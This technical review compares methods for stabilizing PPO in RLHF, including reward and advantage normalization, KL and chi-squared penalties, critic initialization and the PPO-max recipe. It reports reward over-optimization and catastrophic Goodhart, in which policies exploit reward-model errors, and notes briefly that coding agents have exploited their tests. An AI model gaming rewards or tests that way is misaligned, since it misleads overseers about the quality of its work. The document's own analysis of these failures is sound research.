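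The group also tested combinations of these methods in an appendix. Operations on the advantage conflicted with operations on the critic's loss. The report names two combinations that could converge: reward scaling with value-loss clipping, and normalizing and clipping only the reward and the advantage. The group therefore advised against mixing the methods.

The report doesn't explain the conflict, but it may arise because advantages depend on the critic. Value-loss clipping slows the critic's learning, and if its predictions lag far behind rising rewards, most advantages become large and positive. Clipping the advantages tightly then gives many of them the same value. If so, the problem would be worst early in training or whenever rewards change quickly.

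PPO-max doesn't closely follow the group's own advice. It normalizes and clips the reward and also clips the critic's loss, which matches neither of the two combinations above. Its success shows that some mixtures work, so the advice is best read as a warning that these settings interact.

### Why changing the scale alone does little

Some simple algebra explains the null result for reward scaling. The blog post *ppo norm* (2023) argues that normalization without clipping is unnecessary, because adjusting other settings has the same effect. Subtracting the KL penalty from a normalized reward gives

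$$\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma} - \eta\,\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\big(r - \eta\sigma\,\mathrm{KL}\big) - \frac{\bar r}{\sigma}.$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so the critic can learn to predict it and it drops out of the advantage. The factor $1/\sigma$ multiplies every advantage equally, so advantage normalization cancels it. Changing the critic loss coefficient can compensate for the factor's effect on that loss. The only remaining change is to the KL penalty, whose effective coefficient becomes $\eta\sigma$. With a standard deviation of 1.5 and $\eta = 0.05$, training on the normalized reward is equivalent to training on the raw reward with $\eta = 0.075$.

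If the KL penalty is absent or very weak, scaling the rewards should therefore have almost no effect, as the Fudan group found. This is roughly true even without advantage normalization, because optimizers in the Adam family, the usual choice for language models, divide each gradient by its recent typical size and so cancel most of a constant factor.

Clipping isn't linear, so the argument doesn't apply to it. No choice of $\eta$ gives the answers scoring 3.5 and 5.0 the same reward while keeping the gap between 2.3 and 3.5. Any stability the group gained from normalizing and clipping rewards therefore probably came from the clipping.

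Normalization is still useful in practice because it lets a trainer keep the same $\eta$ after changing reward models. For *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained reward models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the same comparisons, with four random seeds each. The average scores on validation data were 2.1, 0.9 and 4.8, and the standard deviations ranged from about 1.4 to 1.9. Relative to the spread of scores, a fixed $\eta$ would therefore be about 40 percent stronger with the 2.8-billion-parameter model than with the largest one.

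### A test of reward whitening

Huang and colleagues set out to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR task) using openly available Pythia models. They used the same learning rate throughout and ran four seeds at each model size. Their PPO runs normalized the advantages, clipped the critic's loss at 0.2 and applied a KL penalty with $\eta = 0.05$. GPT-3.5 then compared the summaries with human-written ones.

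They also tested an optional step, reward whitening, which differs from the Fudan group's reward normalization. It acts on the rewards of individual tokens, after the KL penalty, and takes its statistics from the current minibatch. It also adds the mean back at the end and doesn't clip anything:

$$\tilde r_t = \frac{r_t - m}{s} + m,$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token rewards. Whitening made the summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, the models did about equally well with and without it. GPT-3.5's preference for PPO summaries also rose with their length, so some of the apparent loss may come from the judge's taste for longer text.

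The summaries may be shorter because whitening changes a token reward of 0 to $m(1-1/s)$. Suppose every answer in the minibatch has 30 tokens and a score of 3, and there is no KL penalty. Then the mean $m$ is 0.1 and the standard deviation $s$ is about 0.54. Whitening raises the last token's reward to about 5.49 and lowers the reward of each of the other 29 tokens to −0.086. Each additional token therefore reduces the answer's total reward, and an answer ten tokens longer would need a reward model score about 0.46 points higher to get the same total. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the effect would reverse if the average reward were negative.

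In the example, the policy can still learn to write less even if the critic roughly predicts how many tokens remain. The critic can only predict the expected length, so an answer that stops earlier than expected avoids some of the cost, which raises its advantage. This weakens the argument in *ppo norm* that whitening is replaceable too because the critic can account for the added rewards. Normalizing the score of a whole answer doesn't encourage shorter answers in this way, because it changes only the reward at the last token.

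In the same experiments, these operations didn't reliably prevent collapse. Two of the four runs with the 1-billion-parameter model ended with high KL divergences, around 50 and 85, even though both used advantage normalization and value-loss clipping. They also earned more total reward than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time. One policy had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces.

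### Two tests of advantage normalization

Byun and Perrault (2024), in *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks*, compared PPO with and without advantage normalization on two language tasks, using four random seeds for each. When GPT-2 continued IMDB film reviews and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive text, normalization raised the average reward from 0.77 to 0.89. Normalization lowered the average reward from 6.06 to 5.94 on TL;DR summarization with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

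The paper describes the gain as greater than the loss. Both are 0.12, but the rewards are on different scales, so comparing them directly means little. The gain on film reviews is clearly larger than the variation between seeds, which was 0.01 without normalization and 0.02 with it. On summarization, the reported variation with normalization was 0.08, so the loss could be partly chance.

The summarization reward was also a poor measure of quality. Byun and Perrault found that the reward model gave one empty summary a score of 6.66, above the average for any of their trained models, so a slightly lower reward is weak evidence that the summaries got worse. The sentiment reward is closer to the goal of the film-review task, but reviews that score higher may still be repetitive praise.

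In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) found that when they added advantage normalization, response length fell rapidly and accuracy fell sharply with it. They were training two small reasoning models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, to solve mathematics problems with less text. A wrong answer received a reward of 0. A correct answer received 1 minus a penalty that grew with its length, up to a maximum of $\alpha$, which they set between 0.05 and 0.4. They used PPO without a critic, and computed the advantage of an answer as its reward minus the average reward of the seven other answers to the same problem.

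Their explanation is that normalization cancels the size of the penalty. If all the answers are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1, the mean is $1-\alpha/2$ and the standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$. The shortest answer then has a normalized advantage of

$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73,$$

whatever the value of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the advantage before normalization is only 0.025, so normalization magnifies a mild preference for brevity about 69 times. The effect is much weaker when many answers are wrong. If half of them earn 0, the standard deviation is close to 0.5, and the same 0.025 becomes about 0.05. Normalization is therefore most dangerous when the model already solves most of the problems in a minibatch.

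Chat models could have the same problem. Once a policy consistently writes decent answers, their scores may differ very little, and those differences may mostly reflect reward-model error or a bias toward longer answers. Advantage normalization would enlarge these small differences until they had as much influence as the large, meaningful ones earlier in training.

### Reward scale, task or batch size

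The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes their disagreement hard to trace to one cause.

| Task and model | Answers per gradient step | Operation tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese dialogue, 7-billion model | 32 | Reward normalization and clipping at 0.3 | Stable for a time, then signs of drift |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia | 512 | Reward whitening | Shorter and less preferred, but similar at equal length |
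| Film reviews, GPT-2 | 28 | Advantage normalization | Reward rose from 0.77 to 0.89 |
| Reddit summaries, GPT-J | 32 | Advantage normalization | Reward fell from 6.06 to 5.94 |
| Mathematics, distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 128 | Advantage normalization | Shorter answers and lower accuracy |

Batch size can't explain the most direct disagreement, because Byun and Perrault got opposite results on their two tasks with almost the same number of answers per step. The harmful result in mathematics came with four times as many. Batch size should still matter, because all the tokens in an answer share one score, so 32 answers are closer to 32 independent observations than to thousands. The error in the estimated mean is then about 18 percent of a standard deviation, compared with about 4 percent for 512 answers. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, which compares PPO with direct preference optimization,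 lists both advantage normalization and large batches among its three key techniques for PPO.

Reward scale may explain part of the pattern. The sentiment rewards are below 1, so dividing by the standard deviation probably enlarged most advantages, while on summarization it may have shrunk them. But an Adam-type optimizer would offset much of a constant scale difference. Changes in scale between minibatches are more likely to matter, because the optimizer adapts to them only gradually.

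The way each method computes advantages may be more important. In ordinary PPO, a poor critic can make nearly every advantage in a minibatch positive, so PPO tries to make nearly every token more likely. Subtracting the mean corrects this. The subtraction changes little in Arora and Zanette's method, which already compares each answer with others to the same problem, so that those advantages sum to zero. Normalization could then do little except change the scale, which was what did the harm in their experiment. If this explanation is right, advantage normalization should help most when the critic is poor and do the most harm when all the answers in a minibatch are nearly equally good.

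None of these experiments varied the critic's quality, the batch size and the reward scale separately. Trainers can at least easily measure one side effect of normalization, the share of advantages that change sign. Byun and Perrault found that this share was often above 5 percent on Atari games and usually above 10 percent on simulated robots.

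## The KL penalty and other limits on how far the policy can move

Reward clipping caps the reward for a single answer, but it doesn't limit how far the policy moves to get that reward. Zheng and colleagues concluded that trainers also need to restrict the policy directly. The first report's central claim, stated in its abstract, is that policy constraints are the key factor in making PPO work.

The Fudan group attributes pattern collapse to the policy drifting into text that the reward model scores wrongly. Limits on rewards and advantages seemed only to delay that drift, but with a KL penalty, the curves showed a clear correction late in training. Every constraint the group compared led to convergence at first, but only a KL penalty or an entropy term kept training stable for long. Answers also became much better at a KL divergence of almost zero, so the constraint doesn't seem to prevent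 improvement.

The curves are better evidence for stability than for quality. The win rates in the report are for vanilla PPO and the finished PPO-max models, which combine many choices, so the win rates can't show how much the KL penalty contributed.

### The penalty at each token

The Fudan group subtracts the penalty at each token and estimates the divergence from samples. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 where the reference model gives 0.3 and 0.7. The exact divergence is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.7) \approx 0.19$. A sampled estimate uses only the token the policy wrote, so it is 0.69 for the first token and −0.56 for the second, and it averages about 0.19 over many samples.

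The penalty has two effects, which a rearrangement makes visible:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}) = H(\pi_\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a)\big].$$

The entropy $H$ is high when the policy spreads its probability over many tokens, so the penalty discourages fixed patterns. The other term rewards tokens to which the SFT model assigns high probability, which keeps the text close to the reward model's training data.

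In an appendix, the group varied $\eta$ and found that the looser the penalty, the higher the reward and the larger the drift. This is expected from the objective, because a smaller $\eta$ reduces the penalty on each unit of divergence. The sweep shows that the penalty controls drift, but it doesn't show which coefficient is best, since higher reward doesn't reliably mean better answers. Results fluctuated early in training at every setting.

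The finding that answers improved at almost zero divergence also needs care, because the curve may plot divergence per token. A value of 0.02 per token would look like zero, but over 200 tokens it would add up to 4, making a typical answer about 55 times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model.

### What a coefficient of 0.05 means

The Fudan group set the penalty coefficient $\eta$ to 0.05 and found the penalty critical. According to its report, Anthropic had used 0.001 in 2022 and found no significant effect. The two coefficients are hard to compare without knowing the scale of the reward and the length of the answers, so the results may not conflict. The table gives the total penalty for an answer whose KL divergence is 0.02 at every token.

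| Answer length | Total divergence | Penalty at η = 0.05 | Penalty at η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 4 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| 800 tokens | 16 | 0.8 | 0.016 |
| 16,384 tokens | 328 | 16.4 | 0.33 |

If the reward is clipped at 0.8, the penalty on the 200-token answer is 25% of the maximum reward at $\eta = 0.05$ and 0.5% at $\eta = 0.001$. At 800 tokens, the penalty at $\eta = 0.05$ cancels the maximum reward. The penalty therefore also discourages long answers that depart from the SFT model's style, which helps when the reward model is biased towards long answers.

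Normalizing the reward widens the difference between the two coefficients. It multiplies the effective coefficient by the scores' standard deviation, so a penalty of 0.001 on raw scores would match the Fudan group's only if that standard deviation were 0.02. In Huang and colleagues' reward models, it was 1.4 to 1.9. Anthropic's result probably shows that a tiny penalty does little, which doesn't conflict with the Fudan result.

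Clipping the reward also makes the penalty more dependable. A policy scores higher than the SFT model on the combined objective only if its gain in average reward exceeds $\eta$ times its divergence. Clipping rewards at ±0.8 limits that gain to 1.6, so at $\eta = 0.05$ a policy that scores higher can diverge by at most 32, or 0.16 per token for a 200-token answer. At $\eta = 0.001$ the limit is 1,600, or 8 per token, which is too high to constrain the policy in practice.

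Without clipping there is no such ceiling. At the same coefficient, the two collapsed runs in Huang and colleagues' experiments had KL penalties of about 2.5 and 4.25 points, and their total reward was still higher.

Some trainers avoid choosing a fixed $\eta$. As Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the coefficient during training to hold the divergence near a target. That removes the dependence on reward scale, although the trainer still has to choose the target. (Zheng and colleagues credit the penalty to a 2020 paper on summarization, but Ziegler and colleagues had posted their work in 2019.)

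### Importance sampling, the entropy bonus and the clip

The importance-sampling ratio $\rho_t$ in PPO's objective corrects for the fact that a slightly older policy wrote the answers. The Fudan group tried replacing the older policy's probabilities with those of the reference (SFT) model, so that the ratio always compared the current policy with that model. They likened this to an infinitely large buffer of old answers, which should give bad estimates of the advantage.

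Fixing the ratio did less damage than expected, causing fluctuations only late in training. Combined with a KL penalty, it made training steadier and removed the early fluctuations seen in the sweep, but the final policy was worse. The report doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that clipping, if it is on, limits the total distance the policy can move. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the incentive to raise the probability of a token that starts at 1 percent would end at 1.2 percent for the whole run, whereas normally that limit could move up every round. Such a policy would be very stable but would have little room to improve.

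An entropy bonus rewards the policy for uncertainty about its next token and doesn't use a reference model. The group gave it a weight of 0.01 and had to clip it, because the optimizer otherwise pushes entropy as high as it can. The clipping threshold needed careful tuning, since changing it by only 10 percent made runs fail. When tuned well, the bonus kept training stable but had no obvious advantage over the KL penalty, so the group recommended the penalty.

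The rearranged formula above suggests why the entropy bonus is fragile. The bonus has the entropy term but lacks the term that favors text likely under the SFT model, so it does not distinguish varied sentences from random tokens. A perplexity of 2.5 corresponds to an entropy of about 0.9, while a uniform choice among 32,000 tokens has an entropy of about 10.4, so the optimizer has far more room to raise entropy with nonsense than with good writing.

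The clipped objective was the least useful of the three. Changing the clipping value had little effect in the group's runs, and clipping did not stabilize training as well as the KL penalty. This is unsurprising, since the clip limits only how much the policy changes in a single round.

### A penalty or an earlier stop

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained a policy with KL penalties of different strengths. They trained it against a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters and took their gold scores from a stronger one with 6 billion.

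Gao and colleagues found that policies at the same divergence had the same gold score whatever the penalty. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, which they compare to early stopping. If the gold score peaks at a divergence of 30, for example, a penalty that holds the policy at 30 gives the same quality as stopping an unpenalized run there, and a penalty that holds it at 10 gives the lower quality that the unpenalized run had at 10. Penalized runs also had a larger gap between the training score and the gold score, so Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

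If this holds for the Fudan models, the policies in the $\eta$ sweep would be different stopping points on one path, and the penalty would add no quality that stopping at the right time couldn't provide. But the right time is hard to identify from reward and loss, as Zheng and colleagues had already shown, and a penalty halts the drift without anyone having to notice it. A better stopping signal weakens this advantage. Miao and colleagues used their outlier detector to stop a policy early, and it beat one trained with a KL penalty.

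Gao and colleagues disagree more directly with the Fudan group about PPO's own limit on how far the policy can move in each round. They report that in a well-tuned implementation, this limit makes the policy move away from its initial state much more slowly, and that it appears to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty. They don't know why, and they warn that their result on the penalty may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. The two studies used different models, data and judges, so neither refutes the other, but calling the penalty a "key factor" is too strong when one of them found it unhelpful.

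### When a small divergence allows a large reward

Kwa and colleagues ask whether a KL penalty can work in principle. They split the reward into true usefulness and error, and their answer depends on how often the error takes extreme values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\Pr(X>x) = \infty$ for every $t>0$.

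If the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can provably reach an average reward above any chosen value while its divergence from the base model stays below any chosen limit. The proof constructs such a policy by making answers that score above some high threshold slightly more common.

Suppose the SFT model writes one kind of useless answer once in a billion times, and the reward model gives it 10,000 points. A policy that writes it once in a thousand times, and is otherwise unchanged, gains about 10 points on average. Its KL divergence from the SFT model is only about $0.001 \times \ln(10^6) - 0.001 \approx 0.013$, so at $\eta = 0.05$ the penalty is under 0.001. The quality of the other 999 answers in every thousand is unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

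If rewards are normally distributed, raising their average by $m$ standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least $m^2/2$, so a gain of 10 standard deviations requires at least 50. If the error in the reward is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes the optimal policy arbitrarily useful.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and had Starling score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method for finding adversarial prompts. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of about 0.33, and was so unlikely under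 Llama that writing it 1 percent of the time would add 13.35 to the divergence and about 0.02 to the reward. (The paper gives the gain as 0.0257, but its own numbers multiply to 0.019.)

Catastrophic Goodhart is therefore possible, but these reward models didn't exhibit it. The theorem also shows only that bad low-divergence policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may well not find them. Their result on light-tailed error seems to imply that ordinary over-optimization shouldn't happen either, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because error and usefulness are not independent, since the features that fool a reward model may also make answers worse.

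PPO-max bounds the reward by clipping it, which rules out the extreme case. In the example, clipping at 0.8 reduces the gain from about 10 points to less than 0.001. The theory therefore supports combining reward clipping with a KL penalty more than it supports using the penalty alone.

### Another measure of distance

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence,

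$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)} - 1\right].$$

KL uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, so an answer that becomes a million times more likely adds only 13.8, weighted by how often the policy writes it. Chi-squared uses the ratio itself, so for the once-in-a-billion answer above it comes to about 1,000, compared with 0.013 for KL.

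Their case rests on a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between the training reward and the true reward on the SFT model's answers. Measure each policy's gain over the SFT model in standard deviations, and write $G$ for the gain in true reward and $\tilde G$ for the gain in training reward. Then

$$G \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If the training reward has a correlation of 0.8 with true human preference, a training gain of 0.9 at a chi-squared divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least $(0.9-0.6)/0.8 = 0.375$. At a divergence of 4, the same training gain no longer guarantees any improvement. This gives a formal basis to the Fudan group's reasoning that a rising reward is evidence of improvement only if the policy hasn't moved too far. In practice, nobody knows the correlation exactly.

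Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on RLHF, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one for training. They ran five seeds at each coefficient and reported the median for the best coefficient.

| Constraint | True reward | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no reinforcement learning | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No constraint | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
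| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

The unconstrained policy ended far below its starting point, while both penalties produced a modest improvement. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread across the KL runs, so chi-squared's clearest benefit here is more consistent results. These results support the first report's claim that some constraint matters. However, the experiments don't include early stopping, which might have prevented the unconstrained policy's decline, and the coefficients were chosen using the true reward, which isn't available in real training.

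### Training without a KL penalty

Many developers of reasoning models now leave the penalty out. An influential example is *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. It modifies GRPO, a relative of PPO that replaces the critic with comparisons among several answers to the same question. DAPO removes GRPO's KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning may have to move far from where it started.

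The system raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, to 50 percent, from 30 percent with plain GRPO. The team added five techniques one at a time and measured the score after each. Removing the KL penalty was not one of them, so the gain doesn't show that dropping the penalty helped.

*UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long solutions, also removes the KL penalty, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default algorithm. In *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026) apply PPO with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. Their standard run has only 52 updates, so it provides little evidence about stability over thousands.

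The kind of reward probably matters more than the subject. DAPO gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the team converted its training answers to integers so that a simple rule could check them. This reward is bounded, so a rare answer can't earn an extremely high score, and it has much less error than a learned reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues' theory suggests a penalty weight proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 0.6 at a correlation of $r = 0.8$, 0.14 at 0.99 and zero when the reward is exactly right.

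Another reason to avoid the Fudan group's form of the penalty is that it grows with the length of the answer. DAPO's expected maximum length is 16,384 tokens. At a divergence of 0.02 per token and with a penalty coefficient of 0.05, an answer of that length would lose 16.4 points, while the reward is at most 1. GRPO avoids this problem by averaging its penalty over the tokens.

Training without the KL penalty still requires limits. In its early runs, the DAPO team saw entropy fall quickly and the model give nearly identical answers to some questions. This resembles pattern collapse, though DAPO used no learned reward model. The team loosened the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster, and the AIME score rose from 36 to 38 percent. It kept the lower limit at 0.2 and penalized answers that ran too long. The Fudan group, by contrast, had found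 that the clipping value hardly mattered. Rule-based rewards aren't safe in general either, since coding agents have exploited their tests.

The KL penalty remains common with learned reward models. Liu and colleagues present the KL-regularized objective as the usual one in their 2026 survey, because a policy trained without the penalty may exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The penalty may not be necessary even with a learned reward model, since the Fudan group's second report describes stable PPO runs without it.

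## Starting the policy and critic, and the full PPO-max recipe

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the SFT model, so it helps only if the SFT model is worth staying near. Trainers of chat models usually start the policy as a copy of the SFT model and the critic as a copy of the reward model, a practice that was rare in earlier reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues tested other starting weights by changing how one of the two models was initialized in PPO-max and comparing the early part of training.

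### A policy without supervised fine-tuning

PPO failed when the policy started from the pretrained model without SFT. The policy lost much of its language ability and earned lower rewards than one that started from the SFT model. The group had to plot this policy's KL divergence and perplexity on a separate axis.

The report doesn't explain the failure. One likely reason is that a pretrained model often continues a question instead of answering it, so nearly all its early answers are poor. Normalization still gives the least bad of them a positive reward, and the reward model has to score text unlike its training examples.

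The group concluded that SFT is indispensable in RLHF. Its own experiment supported that conclusion, but it doesn't hold for every newer model. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, applied reinforcement learning directly to two Qwen3 "Base" models, which had not gone through chat fine-tuning. Training worked for both, one on mathematics problems and the other on satisfying written rubrics for open-ended prompts. Those models had probably seen many worked solutions and dialogues during pretraining. The Fudan group itself suggests, in the README of *MOSS-RLHF*, that users without its Chinese SFT model can substitute "a strong base model".

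### Why a reward model makes an imperfect critic

The ranking loss trains a reward model's score only at the end of a finished answer, so the model's scores at earlier tokens may be meaningless. A critic has to make sensible predictions at every token, which is why Zheng and colleagues call the reward model a less than perfect starting point for it.

If the critic starts as a copy of the reward model, PPO-max adds a mismatch of scale, because the critic has to predict normalized and clipped rewards while the reward model outputs raw scores. Suppose the raw scores average 2 and the copied critic predicts 2 at every token. A somewhat better than average answer might earn a normalized reward of 0.5. Ignoring the KL penalty, its last token then has an advantage of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and at $\lambda = 0.9$ the two tokens before it have −1.35 and −1.215, so PPO would make a good answer less likely.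 Once the critic learns that the average reward is about 0, the last token's advantage becomes +0.5.

Value-loss clipping can slow the critic's recovery from a bad start. With a bound of 0.2, moving a prediction by more than 0.2 in one round does little to reduce the loss, so getting from 2 to 0 would take about ten rounds.

The group tried two alternatives to the plain copy. In one, the critic started from the SFT model, with a randomly initialized output layer. This critic had not been trained on human preferences, yet training converged to similar results. That makes sense because the reward model scores answers throughout PPO, so the critic can learn about preferences during training.

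In the other, the group trained the critic alone before updating the policy. This gave the steadiest early phase, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to better advantage estimates. They think ordinary runs fluctuate early because training is mostly correcting the critic, while the policy has no consistent direction to follow. They recommend pretraining the critic instead of using learning-rate warmup, the usual practice of starting with tiny updates and gradually enlarging them. Pretraining improves the advantage estimates before the policy uses them, while warmup makes the policy learn more slowly from bad ones.

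As in the KL experiments, the evidence comes from training curves, which show a smoother start but not better answers.

The instructions for pretraining are also vague. The report describes optimizing "only the reward model" until the value-prediction loss approaches zero, which must refer to the critic. In March 2024, a user asked on the issue list of OpenLMLab, the GitHub organization that hosts the code, how to carry out this step. A critic can't normally reach zero loss on new answers. For example, if an opening phrase leads to a reward of 0.8 half the time and −0.8 the other half, the best prediction is 0, and its average squared error is 0.64. A loss near zero would suggest that the critic had memorized a fixed set of answers. A more practical rule would be to stop when the loss on new answers stops falling.

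*Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, an ICLR 2026 paper, takes the idea further and proposes pretraining the value model directly. It argues that people supply no new information after making their comparisons, so training a reward model and then learning a critic from it is redundant. Pretraining the value model would avoid the mismatch between whole and partial answers. But the value of a partial answer also depends on how the current policy would finish it, so a fixed value model would become less accurate as the policy changes.

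### PPO-max in order

Put together, the choices give the following procedure.

1. Copy the SFT model twice, once as the policy and once as the frozen reference model. Copy the reward model as the critic, and keep the original frozen.
2. Train the critic alone while the policy stays fixed.
3. Have the policy answer a batch of prompts and store the answers in a small buffer.
4. Score each answer with the reward model. Subtract the running mean, divide by the running standard deviation, and clip the result.
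5. Subtract the KL penalty at each token.
6. Compute the advantages with generalized advantage estimation at $\lambda = 0.9$.
7. Update the policy and the critic in smaller batches. Add a loss on pretraining text to the policy's objective, clip the critic's loss, and limit the size of the gradients.
8. Return to step 3 with the updated policy.

The buffer is small because every update makes the stored answers more out of date.

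With the pretraining-text loss, the policy maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppo-clip}}(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{ptx}}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big],$$

where $z$ is ordinary text and $\lambda_{\text{ptx}}$ sets the weight of the second term. PPO-max as the group describes it therefore includes the main feature of PPO-ptx. But the group's language-understanding test lists PPO-max and PPO-ptx as separate models, so the PPO-max model in that test may have lacked the extra loss.

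Global gradient clipping treats all of a model's gradients as one long vector. If its length $\lVert g\rVert$ exceeds a limit $c$, the trainer multiplies the vector by $c/\lVert g\rVert$, which shortens it without changing its direction. Runs with different limits were hard to tell apart, but the group kept clipping on by default.

The choice of $\lambda$ matters more than the report suggests. In the group's test, $\lambda = 0$ was numerically less stable and $\lambda = 1$ was noisier, and the group chose 0.9 following earlier work. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and no discount on later rewards, an error 22 tokens ahead counts for only a tenth as much as one at the current token. In a 200-token answer, the final error has a weight of less than one in a billion for the first token. Early tokens are therefore trained almost entirely on changes in the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens,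 which makes a good critic essential to PPO-max.

### Settings, the long run and the released code

In the PPO experiments, the policy's learning rate was $5\times10^{-7}$ and the critic's was 3.3 times as high, at $1.65\times10^{-6}$. The group sampled answers in batches of 128 and trained both models on batches of 32. Each machine had eight A100 GPUs, 128 CPUs, and a terabyte of memory. To fit the models in GPU memory, the group used ZeRO-2, which divides gradients and optimizer data among the GPUs, and gradient checkpointing, which recomputes intermediate results during training instead of storing them all.

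These settings include a learning-rate warmup over the first 10 percent of steps, although the group recommends pretraining the critic instead. The description of PPO-max doesn't make clear whether the final recipe uses both.

The group ran PPO-max for 10,000 steps, and its training curves stayed stable throughout. If the run used the same 28,000 prompts as the other experiments, the policy went through them about 11 times if each step trained on 32 new answers, or about 46 times if each step was a full round of 128 answers. The run may have used more prompts, since the group also credits PPO-max with allowing a larger training corpus.

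Either way, the run lasted long enough to be a serious test. But the group's claim that PPO-max "ensures" long-term stability is too strong, because one run can't show how often others would fail. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the random seed alone could determine whether a run collapsed.

The report also leaves out several settings that someone repeating the work would need:

- the clipping bounds for the reward and for the critic's loss in PPO-max
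- the limit for gradient clipping
- the size of the buffer
- the weight of the pretraining-text loss
- the length of critic pretraining

Zheng and colleagues refer readers to the code for these details. The *MOSS-RLHF* README describes it as the complete PPO-max implementation and gives one launch script for Chinese and one for English, but lists no hyperparameters. The scripts' defaults may differ from the published values, so anyone reproducing the work should check them against the report first.

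The missing bounds matter because PPO-max clips both rewards and the critic's loss, despite the group's advice against mixing such methods. The group says it carefully calibrated the components to avoid interference, but it doesn't describe the calibration or report a PPO-max run without value-loss clipping. The published text doesn't show whether the value-loss bound is so loose that it might do nothing, or so tight that it could slow the critic and cause the conflict the group warns about.

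### What later toolkits kept

*OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an open-source training framework, shares several stabilizing tricks with PPO-max. It starts the critic from the reward model and freezes the policy at first, which in effect pretrains the critic. It also uses a KL term, reward normalization, a loss on pretraining text, generalized advantage estimation and a lower learning rate for the policy than for the critic.

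Hu and colleagues' recipe also differs from PPO-max. They normalize advantages using statistics from all GPUs together, which the written description of PPO-max doesn't include. They keep learning-rate warmup alongside the initial freeze, and their list doesn't include value-loss clipping or gradient clipping.

Hu and colleagues note that some frameworks save memory by merging the policy and critic into one network, but a merged network can't start its critic from the reward model's weights. This limitation may matter little, since a critic built on the SFT model did about as well in the Fudan experiment. That experiment didn't test whether merging causes other problems.

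| Setting | Zheng and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Qi and colleagues, small test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Critic learning rate | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Critic's rate relative to the policy's | 3.3 times | 18 times | 10 times |
| Answers per round | 128 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Answers per training step | 32 | 128 | 256 |

The two later groups let the critic learn much faster relative to the policy, and they collect eight times as many answers before each update. Both changes should reduce the harm from a poor starting critic.

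Hu and colleagues tested their settings on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answers to the SFT model's in 63.5 percent of comparisons on 160 prompts, with a standard error of 3.8 points. Hu and colleagues didn't remove the tricks one at a time, so the result is reasonable evidence that they work together but can't show which of them matter.

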